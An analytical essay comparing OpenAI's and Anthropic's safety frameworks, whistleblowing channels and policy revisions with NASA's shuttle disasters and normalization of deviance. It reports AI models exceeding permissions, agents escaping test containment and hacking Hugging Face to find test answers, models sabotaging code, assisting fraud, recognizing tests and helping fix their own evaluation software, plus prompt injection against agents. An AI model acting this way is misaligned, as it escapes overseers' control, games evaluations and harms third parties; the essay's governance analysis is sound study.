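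The report and the colleagues' criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. If both have to agree, the officer has a veto. But the policy does not specify what happens if they disagree, who appoints the officer, or whether the officer reports to the chief executive. An officer who reported to the chief executive would need unusual confidence to use a veto.

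Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, normally learn of the decision after the two officials have made it. They have to approve it only when Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk," the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. OpenAI has a similar clause, which lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The clause does not itself require a board vote, but OpenAI would have to publicly admit relaxing its safeguards, remain more cautious than the competitor, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

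NASA held a readiness review before every shuttle flight, but Anthropic does not produce a Risk Report for every model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. It can also start using a powerful new model internally between reports, but the next report must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. If the decision was a mistake, the model might already have been in use for months.

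NASA granted waivers far too easily, but they had to be requested before the flight. Anthropic has no formal equivalent. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep to that description or disclose noteworthy departures from it, usually in the next report.

Anthropic also controls the definition that triggers compulsory outside review. It must get a review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or is about to, probably because AI is doing the research.

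Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, AI tools that only keep progress from slowing down do not cross the threshold, however much they contribute. The company said it wanted to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement but had found this hard to define. In February it had written that a related threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic 2026).

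The explanation is plausible, and the board has to approve changes to the policy. But the company that would face the review also sets the threshold, and it made both changes while its models were improving quickly. An outside body might have made the same changes, but people would have had less reason to doubt its motive.

### How an employee can object

Any OpenAI employee can report a possible violation of the 2025 framework or a concern about how the company is implementing it. OpenAI promises to investigate and to correct any problem it confirms. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. Employees who ask can therefore find out whether the leadership went against the group's advice.

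Under the procedure Anthropic describes, staff can report violations anonymously and choose who receives the report, including an executive who does not work for the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports and prompt notice of any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might break the policy.

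These procedures work best when an employee thinks the company has broken its own rules. They are harder to apply when the employee believes that everyone followed the rules and still reached a dangerous conclusion. Boisjoly, for example, objected to the engineering judgment, not to a breach of procedure. OpenAI's wording about "implementation" may be broad enough to cover such an objection, but the framework does not describe a way to appeal a decision to release a model.

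At Anthropic, an employee can challenge the judgment itself by criticizing a draft Risk Report. The criticism goes to the two decision-makers and then to the board and the Trust, so a manager cannot settle the dispute and keep it from his superiors, as Mulloy did when he called Aldrich without mentioning it. However, the policy does not require anyone to answer the critic or to hold the release while the board reads the criticism. NASA's dissent procedure, by contrast, guarantees a written decision and a right of appeal.

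Employees also need to see the evidence before they can criticize it. Until July, Anthropic promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. It now promises complete copies to at least 200 employees and lightly edited ones to the rest. The change is understandable because the company had grown and some of the material was very sensitive. Two hundred is still far more people than knew about Thiokol's objection the night before the launch.

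### Compared with the Columbia Board's proposal

Neither company's published framework gives its safety staff the full set of powers that the Columbia Board wanted for NASA's technical authority:

| Columbia Board's criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of requirements | The Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of each threat. Legal staff oversee changes to the 2026 framework | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust |
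| Sole power over waivers | No. The leadership can reject the group's advice | No. The officer shares the decision with the chief executive, and Anthropic can report departures from its safeguards afterwards |
| Power to declare an anomaly | In part. The group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Who classifies an incident is not stated | Who judges that a model has crossed a threshold is not stated. The officer interprets the policy |
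| Independent verification of readiness | Optional | Compulsory only in some cases, and after the two officials have decided |
| Separate funding | Not stated | Not stated. The officer oversees whether the policy has enough resources |
| No schedule duty | Not stated. The group should avoid unnecessary disruption | Not stated |

These documents do not show whether safety work depends on money from the projects it checks, as it did at NASA. The gaps in the table do not prove that the safety teams are short of money or that product managers control them, because a company can protect a team's budget without saying so publicly.

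OpenAI's group comes closest to the Columbia Board's proposal in its power to classify dangers. It makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a doubtful case, so a product team cannot avoid a review by calling a new model a minor update. Mulloy's booster project was free to classify its own problems, and it chose not to log O-ring erosion as an anomaly.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more authority over the final decision than OpenAI's safety group, which can only recommend. The same person also helps write the scaling policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives complaints about violations. Giving one person all these jobs makes it clear who is responsible, but if the officer misjudges a risk, no other safety official has the authority to correct the mistake.

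### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it after internal safety tests, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In those tests the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do.

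This was a serious defect in a system meant to carry out long tasks on its own. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had gone outside the limits of a test and attacked a real company. A model that exceeds its permissions in a laboratory might do the same on a customer's computer, where its developer would have less control over what it could reach.

In November, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back and gave this as an example of taking more time to meet its safety standards. It does not seem to have disclosed who made the decision, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release, whether the leadership agreed at once, or whether the board committee stepped in.

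If the group advised against the release and the leadership accepted this, the framework worked as OpenAI wrote it. If executives decided by themselves, the outcome depended on how cautious they were that month. If the group recommended release and someone overruled it, the safety review missed a problem that others thought was serious.

The decision is still good evidence that test results can stop a release OpenAI had already planned. Like NASA's month-long wait before STS-119, it came while the company could still fix the problem, and it put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead. But NASA's records show who refused to approve that launch and why, so later managers could learn from the argument as well as the result.

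### Outside assessors

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to allowing this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hinted at a similar step in his response, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. OpenAI published its plan later that month.

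OpenAI would let private and nonprofit organizations examine four areas, according to a Russian technology site's report, *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026). The first is its safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough to train, test or release. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports each argument and whether OpenAI met its own conditions. They would also look for training methods that might reward a model for deception or sabotage.

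Assessors would also run realistic tests of the most important safeguards, including the filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would review OpenAI's own tests of dangerous capabilities and could investigate serious incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions, as outsiders had already done after the Hugging Face attack.

The work could last for weeks or months and would not be tied to particular releases. This would give assessors time to do their own analysis, which the Columbia Board thought NASA's safety staff badly needed. It also means OpenAI could release a model while an assessment was under way. OpenAI's plan does not give assessors a launch key like the one the RAND task force proposed for the shuttle. The assessors' findings could change a model's safety case, but OpenAI would still decide how to respond.

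OpenAI also wants to agree on the scope of each assessment beforehand and to limit access to protect its intellectual property. Some limits are necessary, since a leak could help an attacker or a competitor. But an assessor limited to the agreed questions may miss a danger that nobody thought to include. When the report appeared, OpenAI was still discussing pilot projects with several organizations, so the independence of these reviews had not yet been tested.

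Anthropic has more detailed rules for choosing the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. A reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its business should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. Its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. The Trust must approve the choice, and since April 2026 it can also demand a review that the policy does not otherwise require.

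Reviewers see almost everything in the report and can publish their disagreements, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they protect confidential information. They receive the report within a week of when the board does and have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. Anthropic calls this an experiment and hopes to have reviewers finish before the board sees the report, but the two officials would still have made their decision before the reviewers commented.

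Anthropic also commissions a separate outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers do not judge whether the company's decisions were safe.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek financial penalties if they do not. OpenAI's May 2026 document serves as the company's framework under the Act, so the document's rule against releasing a model with unacceptable remaining risk has more legal weight than an ordinary company promise.

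OpenAI still has a lot of freedom in applying that rule. It defines the risk levels, chooses the tests and judges whether the result is acceptable. It "may" ask outside experts for help. If OpenAI followed its own process carefully but reached the wrong answer, a regulator might struggle to show that the company had broken its framework.

The Act also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to investigate that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

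Anthropic promises in its own policy to protect employees who report violations of that policy. It also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. This matters because an employee who has signed an agreement never to criticize the company may stay silent even if a court would not enforce the agreement.

A safety employee in California can now report a dangerous model to the attorney general with some legal protection, but the company does not have to delay the release because of the report. Such protection might have helped McDonald and Boisjoly after they testified, but it would have done little for them on the night of the teleconference.

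## How far the shuttle findings apply to AI laboratories

Several writers have compared AI companies with NASA before its shuttle disasters. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the comparison most fully in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, and believe they are the first to apply Vaughan's theory at length to the leading AI companies. They also draw on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They conclude that an AI company could complete all its safety checks and still drift toward a catastrophe, because the drift happens within the checks themselves.

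### Four mechanisms and the evidence for them

The argument rests on four mechanisms that earlier researchers had found in accidents of this kind:

| Mechanism | How it works | Claimed counterpart in AI | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Safety checks cost time, so people who want to wait have to justify it | Companies race one another, and the United States races China | Research on AI races, and government strategies that treat AI as a security matter |
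| False assurance from prior success | People take the absence of a disaster as proof of safety | A model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, so its developer trusts both the model and the tests | Models that did well on tests but behaved worryingly in ways the tests did not cover |
| Structural secrecy | The division of work keeps warnings from people who could act on them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach or influence release decisions | Public resignations of safety researchers |
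| Erosion of independent oversight | Regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks | The frameworks themselves, and the shortage of experts outside the companies |

The evidence is strongest on oversight. Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled their own engineers. AI companies also judge their own products, and they face fewer outside checks than Boeing did. The word "erosion" doesn't quite fit AI, though, because AI never had a strong regulator to weaken.

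Production pressure is also easy to see. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now a public company worth about $1 trillion. But Barkett and colleagues also claim that the burden of proof has shifted at AI companies as it did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2014 to 2018, before any AI company had a safety framework, so those three are not evidence of who bore the burden of proof before a recent release. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out, which is the opposite of the shift they describe.

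The resignations are stronger evidence of disagreement than of secrecy. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping future AI systems under control, left in 2024 and complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. His managers may have heard his concerns and rejected them, as Thiokol's managers did with Boisjoly's.

Before Challenger, NASA had all four of the mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues identify in AI companies. It had a demanding launch schedule, took comfort from safe landings, kept the O-ring dispute from senior officials and let its safety offices shrink. This contradicts their claim that the older accidents each involved only one of the mechanisms, so having all four at once does not show that AI companies are worse placed than NASA was.

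### Trusting agents because nothing has gone wrong

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, makes a narrower claim about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an e-mail, and an agent that reads it may obey them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes Rehberger's warning that companies let agents act on such material anyway and gradually drop human checks because "it worked last time." Rehberger argues that these companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

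This is probably the closest match to the O-rings, because developers know about a specific flaw and tolerate it while it does little visible harm. The lack of visible harm is even weaker evidence of safety here than it was for the shuttle. Every launch put the O-rings under pressure, but a company cannot tell whether its agents resisted attackers or whether few attackers tried. The claim would be fairly easy to test by counting the agents that can spend money or delete files without a person's approval and checking whether the number is growing. The passage Willison quotes describes the trend but does not measure it.

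A former spacecraft engineer made a broader comparison in *Reflections on safety*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site. The engineer had been at a launch console when an uncrewed rocket carrying supplies to the International Space Station exploded, and later moved into AI risk management. The engineer mainly criticizes developers for building larger models before evaluating the risks, and without understanding how the models work. Even in their safety plans, the companies seemed to assume that the models would keep growing.

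*Reflections on safety* also gives the shuttle's final record of two losses in 135 missions, or one in 67.5. The working engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was roughly right, while the managers' 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of nearly 1,500. Nobody can yet check forecasts of an AI catastrophe this way.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety policy offers a more specific test. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advance faster than its safety procedures. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and removed the pledge.

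Under the new version, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved some stricter future measures, such as protecting its models from theft by foreign governments, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic will adopt these measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone.

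Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, described it as "learning from design flaws." Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to meet the requirements in that time without a pause, possibly lasting years, or restrictions with much the same effect. The old policy therefore gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, and shuttle managers had a similar reason not to log O-ring erosion as an anomaly.

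Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes and had seen few specifics about who promised what. But thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. His expectations therefore do not settle what its staff told people.

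He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A footnote in the policy had always contained an exception for competitors.

### Learning or drift?

Barkett and colleagues admit that a company revising its safety policy could be learning from experience or getting used to danger. To tell which, they suggest looking at many revisions together. They would expect a company that is learning to revise its policy when it gets new safety information, and to make its thresholds more precise or stricter. They would expect a company that is getting used to danger to revise its policy in response to competition, loosen its procedures and give more weight to what its rivals do.

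Anthropic publishes a dated list of its revisions, which makes a rough version of this test possible:

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three; a broader exception for competitors | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for help with weapons programs; a more detailed one for AI research | More precise |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders no longer covered by the security standard | Looser |
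| 3.0, February 2026 | No pledge to pause; regular risk reports and published safety goals | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's outside trust can demand an external review | Stricter |

Two of the changes that loosened Anthropic's rules look a little like the shuttle's expanding limits. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and the next version of the rules doubled the time allowed. The company reasonably said that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for one level of safeguards in the same month that it first put that level into effect. Karnofsky thought that protecting the models from the company's own skilled, authorized staff would have been unrealistic in the time available, so the deadline seems to have influenced what the company counted as secure enough.

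The competitor exception fits the prediction of drift best. According to GovAI, the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version covered any developer about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By 2026 the stricter measures depended from the start on competitors.

The timing of the February revision is less informative. Anthropic had closed a $30 billion funding round 12 days earlier, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a blog post that doesn't claim the money caused the change. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that on the day of the revision, the US defense secretary gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. But Karnofsky had been pushing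 for the new policy for about a year. A leading AI company also raises money, releases a model or faces a rival's release so often that almost any revision would fall close to one of these events.

Anthropic's stated reasons are more informative than the dates. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic's explanation about the pledge to pause therefore points to competition, while its explanation of the ambiguous thresholds points to learning. The laboratory trial supports the explanation about the thresholds.

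Anthropic has also met some of its new goals. In October 2026, nearly three months early, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). This is some evidence that the published goals lead to real work, although the company set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

A third possibility is that Anthropic knowingly accepted more risk because it thought the alternative was worse. The engineers and managers Vaughan studied did not notice how far their standard had moved, while Anthropic announced and explained its change. Dropping the pledge was closer to Michael Griffin's open decision to fly STS-121 than to the gradual acceptance of O-ring damage. An open decision can still be wrong, but critics can see and debate it.

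### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped the networks meant to contain them during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were looking for answers to the test, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Barkett and colleagues cite the attack as proof that their concern about false assurance is "no longer hypothetical."

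The attack shows that OpenAI's containment failed. Showing normalization of deviance would also require evidence of earlier escapes that OpenAI had recorded, studied and accepted, as Thiokol and Marshall did with eroded O-rings. Barkett and colleagues name none. If OpenAI had accepted such escapes, the attack would closely resemble the Challenger accident. If this was the first serious escape, the company may have overestimated its defenses without having grown used to their failures.

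There had been more general warnings. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's researchers had found in controlled tests that increasingly independent models would sabotage code, assist fraud and manipulate information. These results are more like Thompson's bench tests of cold O-rings than like damage on a returning shuttle, because they showed that models could do these things but not how often they did them in normal use.

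Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 may be an example of an accepted anomaly. A forum post, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, points out that the company, under time pressure, used the model to fix software for testing that same model. Anthropic disclosed this and called the chance that a model might interfere with its own tests "a risk we are actively monitoring." The wording resembles NASA's "accepted risk," because the company named a danger and released the model anyway. This single case does not establish a pattern, and it would matter more if later models did the same work and nobody remarked on it.

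OpenAI did not treat the July attack as normal. Its pauses in training and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence against drift, but NASA also reacted strongly to O-ring damage at first. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, then waived it flight after flight. OpenAI's response to a fifth or sixth minor escape will be better evidence of whether it has grown used to them.

### Where the comparison weakens

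The shuttle had design requirements, such as the rule against shedding debris, that anyone could compare with the hardware. AI developers have no comparable specification for everything a model may do, so it is often unclear what would count as a deviation. This makes it harder to prove that a laboratory has normalized deviations. Drift is also harder to notice because, as Barkett and colleagues argue, common practice becomes the standard when there is no other.

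Some of the companies' promises are precise enough to check. According to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards before it trained models that needed the third. It activated the third level in May 2025, and GovAI confirms that Anthropic never clearly defined the fourth. Anthropic had rewritten the policy by then, so it may not have broken the rules in force, but a company that can rewrite its own requirements can avoid a violation without meeting the original standard.

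Failures are also harder to measure in AI. Thiokol could measure damage to an O-ring to a thousandth of an inch, while Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that its models may recognize when it is testing them, according to Hindustan Times. Barkett and colleagues think this increases the danger, since nobody can correct a fault they cannot see. They are probably right about the danger, but the same point weakens their theory. If visible faults and their absence are both causes for concern, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

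*We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the comparison is too favorable to AI companies. NASA requires the chance of killing the crew on a launch to be no higher than 1 in 270, while Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 percent. NASA's engineers also understand most of what happens inside a rocket, whereas AI companies understand their own systems much less well.

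The contrast in knowledge between NASA and AI laboratories is real, but *If Anyone Builds It* gives NASA too much credit for taking its risk limit seriously. A limit works only if managers estimate the risk accurately, and the shuttle managers of 1986 would have thought they met this one easily.

An AI model also has no single launch moment. A company may use it internally, offer it to a few customers, release it widely and keep changing it. The company can usually withdraw it too, while NASA could not call back a shuttle after liftoff. This gives AI companies more chances to correct a mistake, so the shuttle findings may be too pessimistic for them in this respect.

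Gradual release lets a company pass the point where it should have stopped without anyone having to decide to proceed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any decision about public release. The handling of the image requests during Columbia's flight, when no manager had to sign a refusal, is a better guide to this problem than the Thiokol teleconference. Barkett and colleagues suggest that a model should advance to each new stage only with positive evidence that it is safe, and that someone other than the people releasing it should be able to stop it.

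AI companies also talk about danger far more openly than NASA did. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Its draft prospectus had about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business, according to Hindustan Times. Vaughan's theory explains why people fail to see a danger, so it explains less about executives who describe the danger in detail and continue developing the technology.

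Companies have several motives for that openness. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia University, says approved disclosures limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Barkett and colleagues add that safety warnings are part of some companies' commercial identity. Frequent warnings can also become routine, as they did with the O-rings. The openness still lets outsiders compare what a company says with what it does, but it does not give any safety official the power to stop a release.

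### Objections that came to nothing

After an accident, investigators look back through the records, find ignored warnings and conclude that ignoring such warnings is dangerous. They rarely examine programs that ignored similar warnings and never had an accident.

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. This limits what readers can infer about an AI company from the presence of the same mechanisms.

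Suppose that 2 percent of organizations doing dangerous work have a disaster, and that all the organizations that have one had the four mechanisms beforehand. If 90 percent of the organizations that avoid disaster also have the mechanisms, finding them in a company raises its estimated chance of disaster only to 2.2 percent. If 10 percent have them, the estimate rises to about 17 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how common the mechanisms are in organizations that stay safe, which cannot be learned from three accidents.

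Research across whole industries does not solve this problem. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies, by Nejc Sedlar and three co-authors, which found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But the review covered studies that had already applied the idea of normalization, so it was likely to find normalization. And if the dynamics are present even in aviation, which is now very safe, they may be a poor predictor of disaster.

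Overruled objections raise the same difficulty. NASA recorded the two "no-go" votes before STS-121, which landed safely, but most objections that come before a safe outcome leave little trace. Some were probably wrong, and others may have been right about a serious risk that happened not to cause harm that time. Nobody can say how often managers should have listened unless both kinds are counted.

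The public testimony about AI companies is selective too. Barkett and colleagues want researchers to compare the accounts of people who left, including Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. People who resign over safety are more likely than colleagues who stayed and got their way to say their company ignored them. Those colleagues have salaries and shares to protect, so interviewing only them would create the opposite bias.

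A fairer study would compare similar projects with and without independent checks. *Reflections on safety* offers a small example from the US Navy, which has lost no submarine certified under its SUBSAFE program since 1963. The Navy did lose the Scorpion in 1968, after leaving it uncertified because of schedule pressure. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on one loss, whose cause is still disputed. AI companies could provide much better evidence by recording every formal safety objection when someone makes it, along with the decision and the outcome.

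### What if a competitor will not wait?

The most serious difference between the two fields may be competition. Thiokol's managers could have waited for warmer weather without a rival launching a more dangerous shuttle in the meantime. If a cautious AI company stops, a less careful one may take the lead, and total risk could rise. This argument was the main justification for Anthropic's new policy, and Karnofsky added that a company that paused without strong proof of danger would probably seem to be crying wolf.

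A sceptic could therefore accept all the shuttle boards' findings and still doubt that they help AI laboratories. Safety authority worked for the Navy because the Navy controlled its own submarines, but an official who could stop Anthropic's models could not stop OpenAI's or China's. The four mechanisms are also common enough to fit almost any large organization. And AI companies have recently delayed models and paused training, which the theory does not obviously predict.

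But competition affects what a company should do about a risk, not how large the risk from its own model is. An independent official can still judge whether a model is dangerous, even if the chief executive then decides that falling behind would be worse. Keeping the two judgments separate makes it harder for the executive to persuade everyone that a model is safe when the company needs to release it.

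Every company can also cite its rivals as a reason to go ahead, so the argument works better as a case for common rules than as a permanent excuse. GovAI accepted that the problem was real, but thought Anthropic's logic should have led it to campaign harder for regulation. Amodei has since moved in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed laws that would require audits and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

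After the Apollo fire of 1967, NASA halted crewed flights for 20 months while the Soviet Union was trying to reach the Moon, and it still got there first. This shows that a determined rival does not always make a long delay fatal to a program. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* treats the episode as proof that caution can win a race, but one success cannot prove that, and a lead of months may be worth more in AI than it was in the 1960s.

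Barkett and colleagues also argue against waiting for firmer evidence before acting. Investigators could work out why Challenger was lost, and NASA could fix the joint and fly again. A large enough AI failure might leave no chance to recover, or might be too hard to understand for anyone to learn from it. This is a good reason to adopt measures that would be worthwhile even if the comparison with NASA is wrong, such as requiring managers to answer safety objections in writing before a release. It does not make the comparison itself any more accurate.
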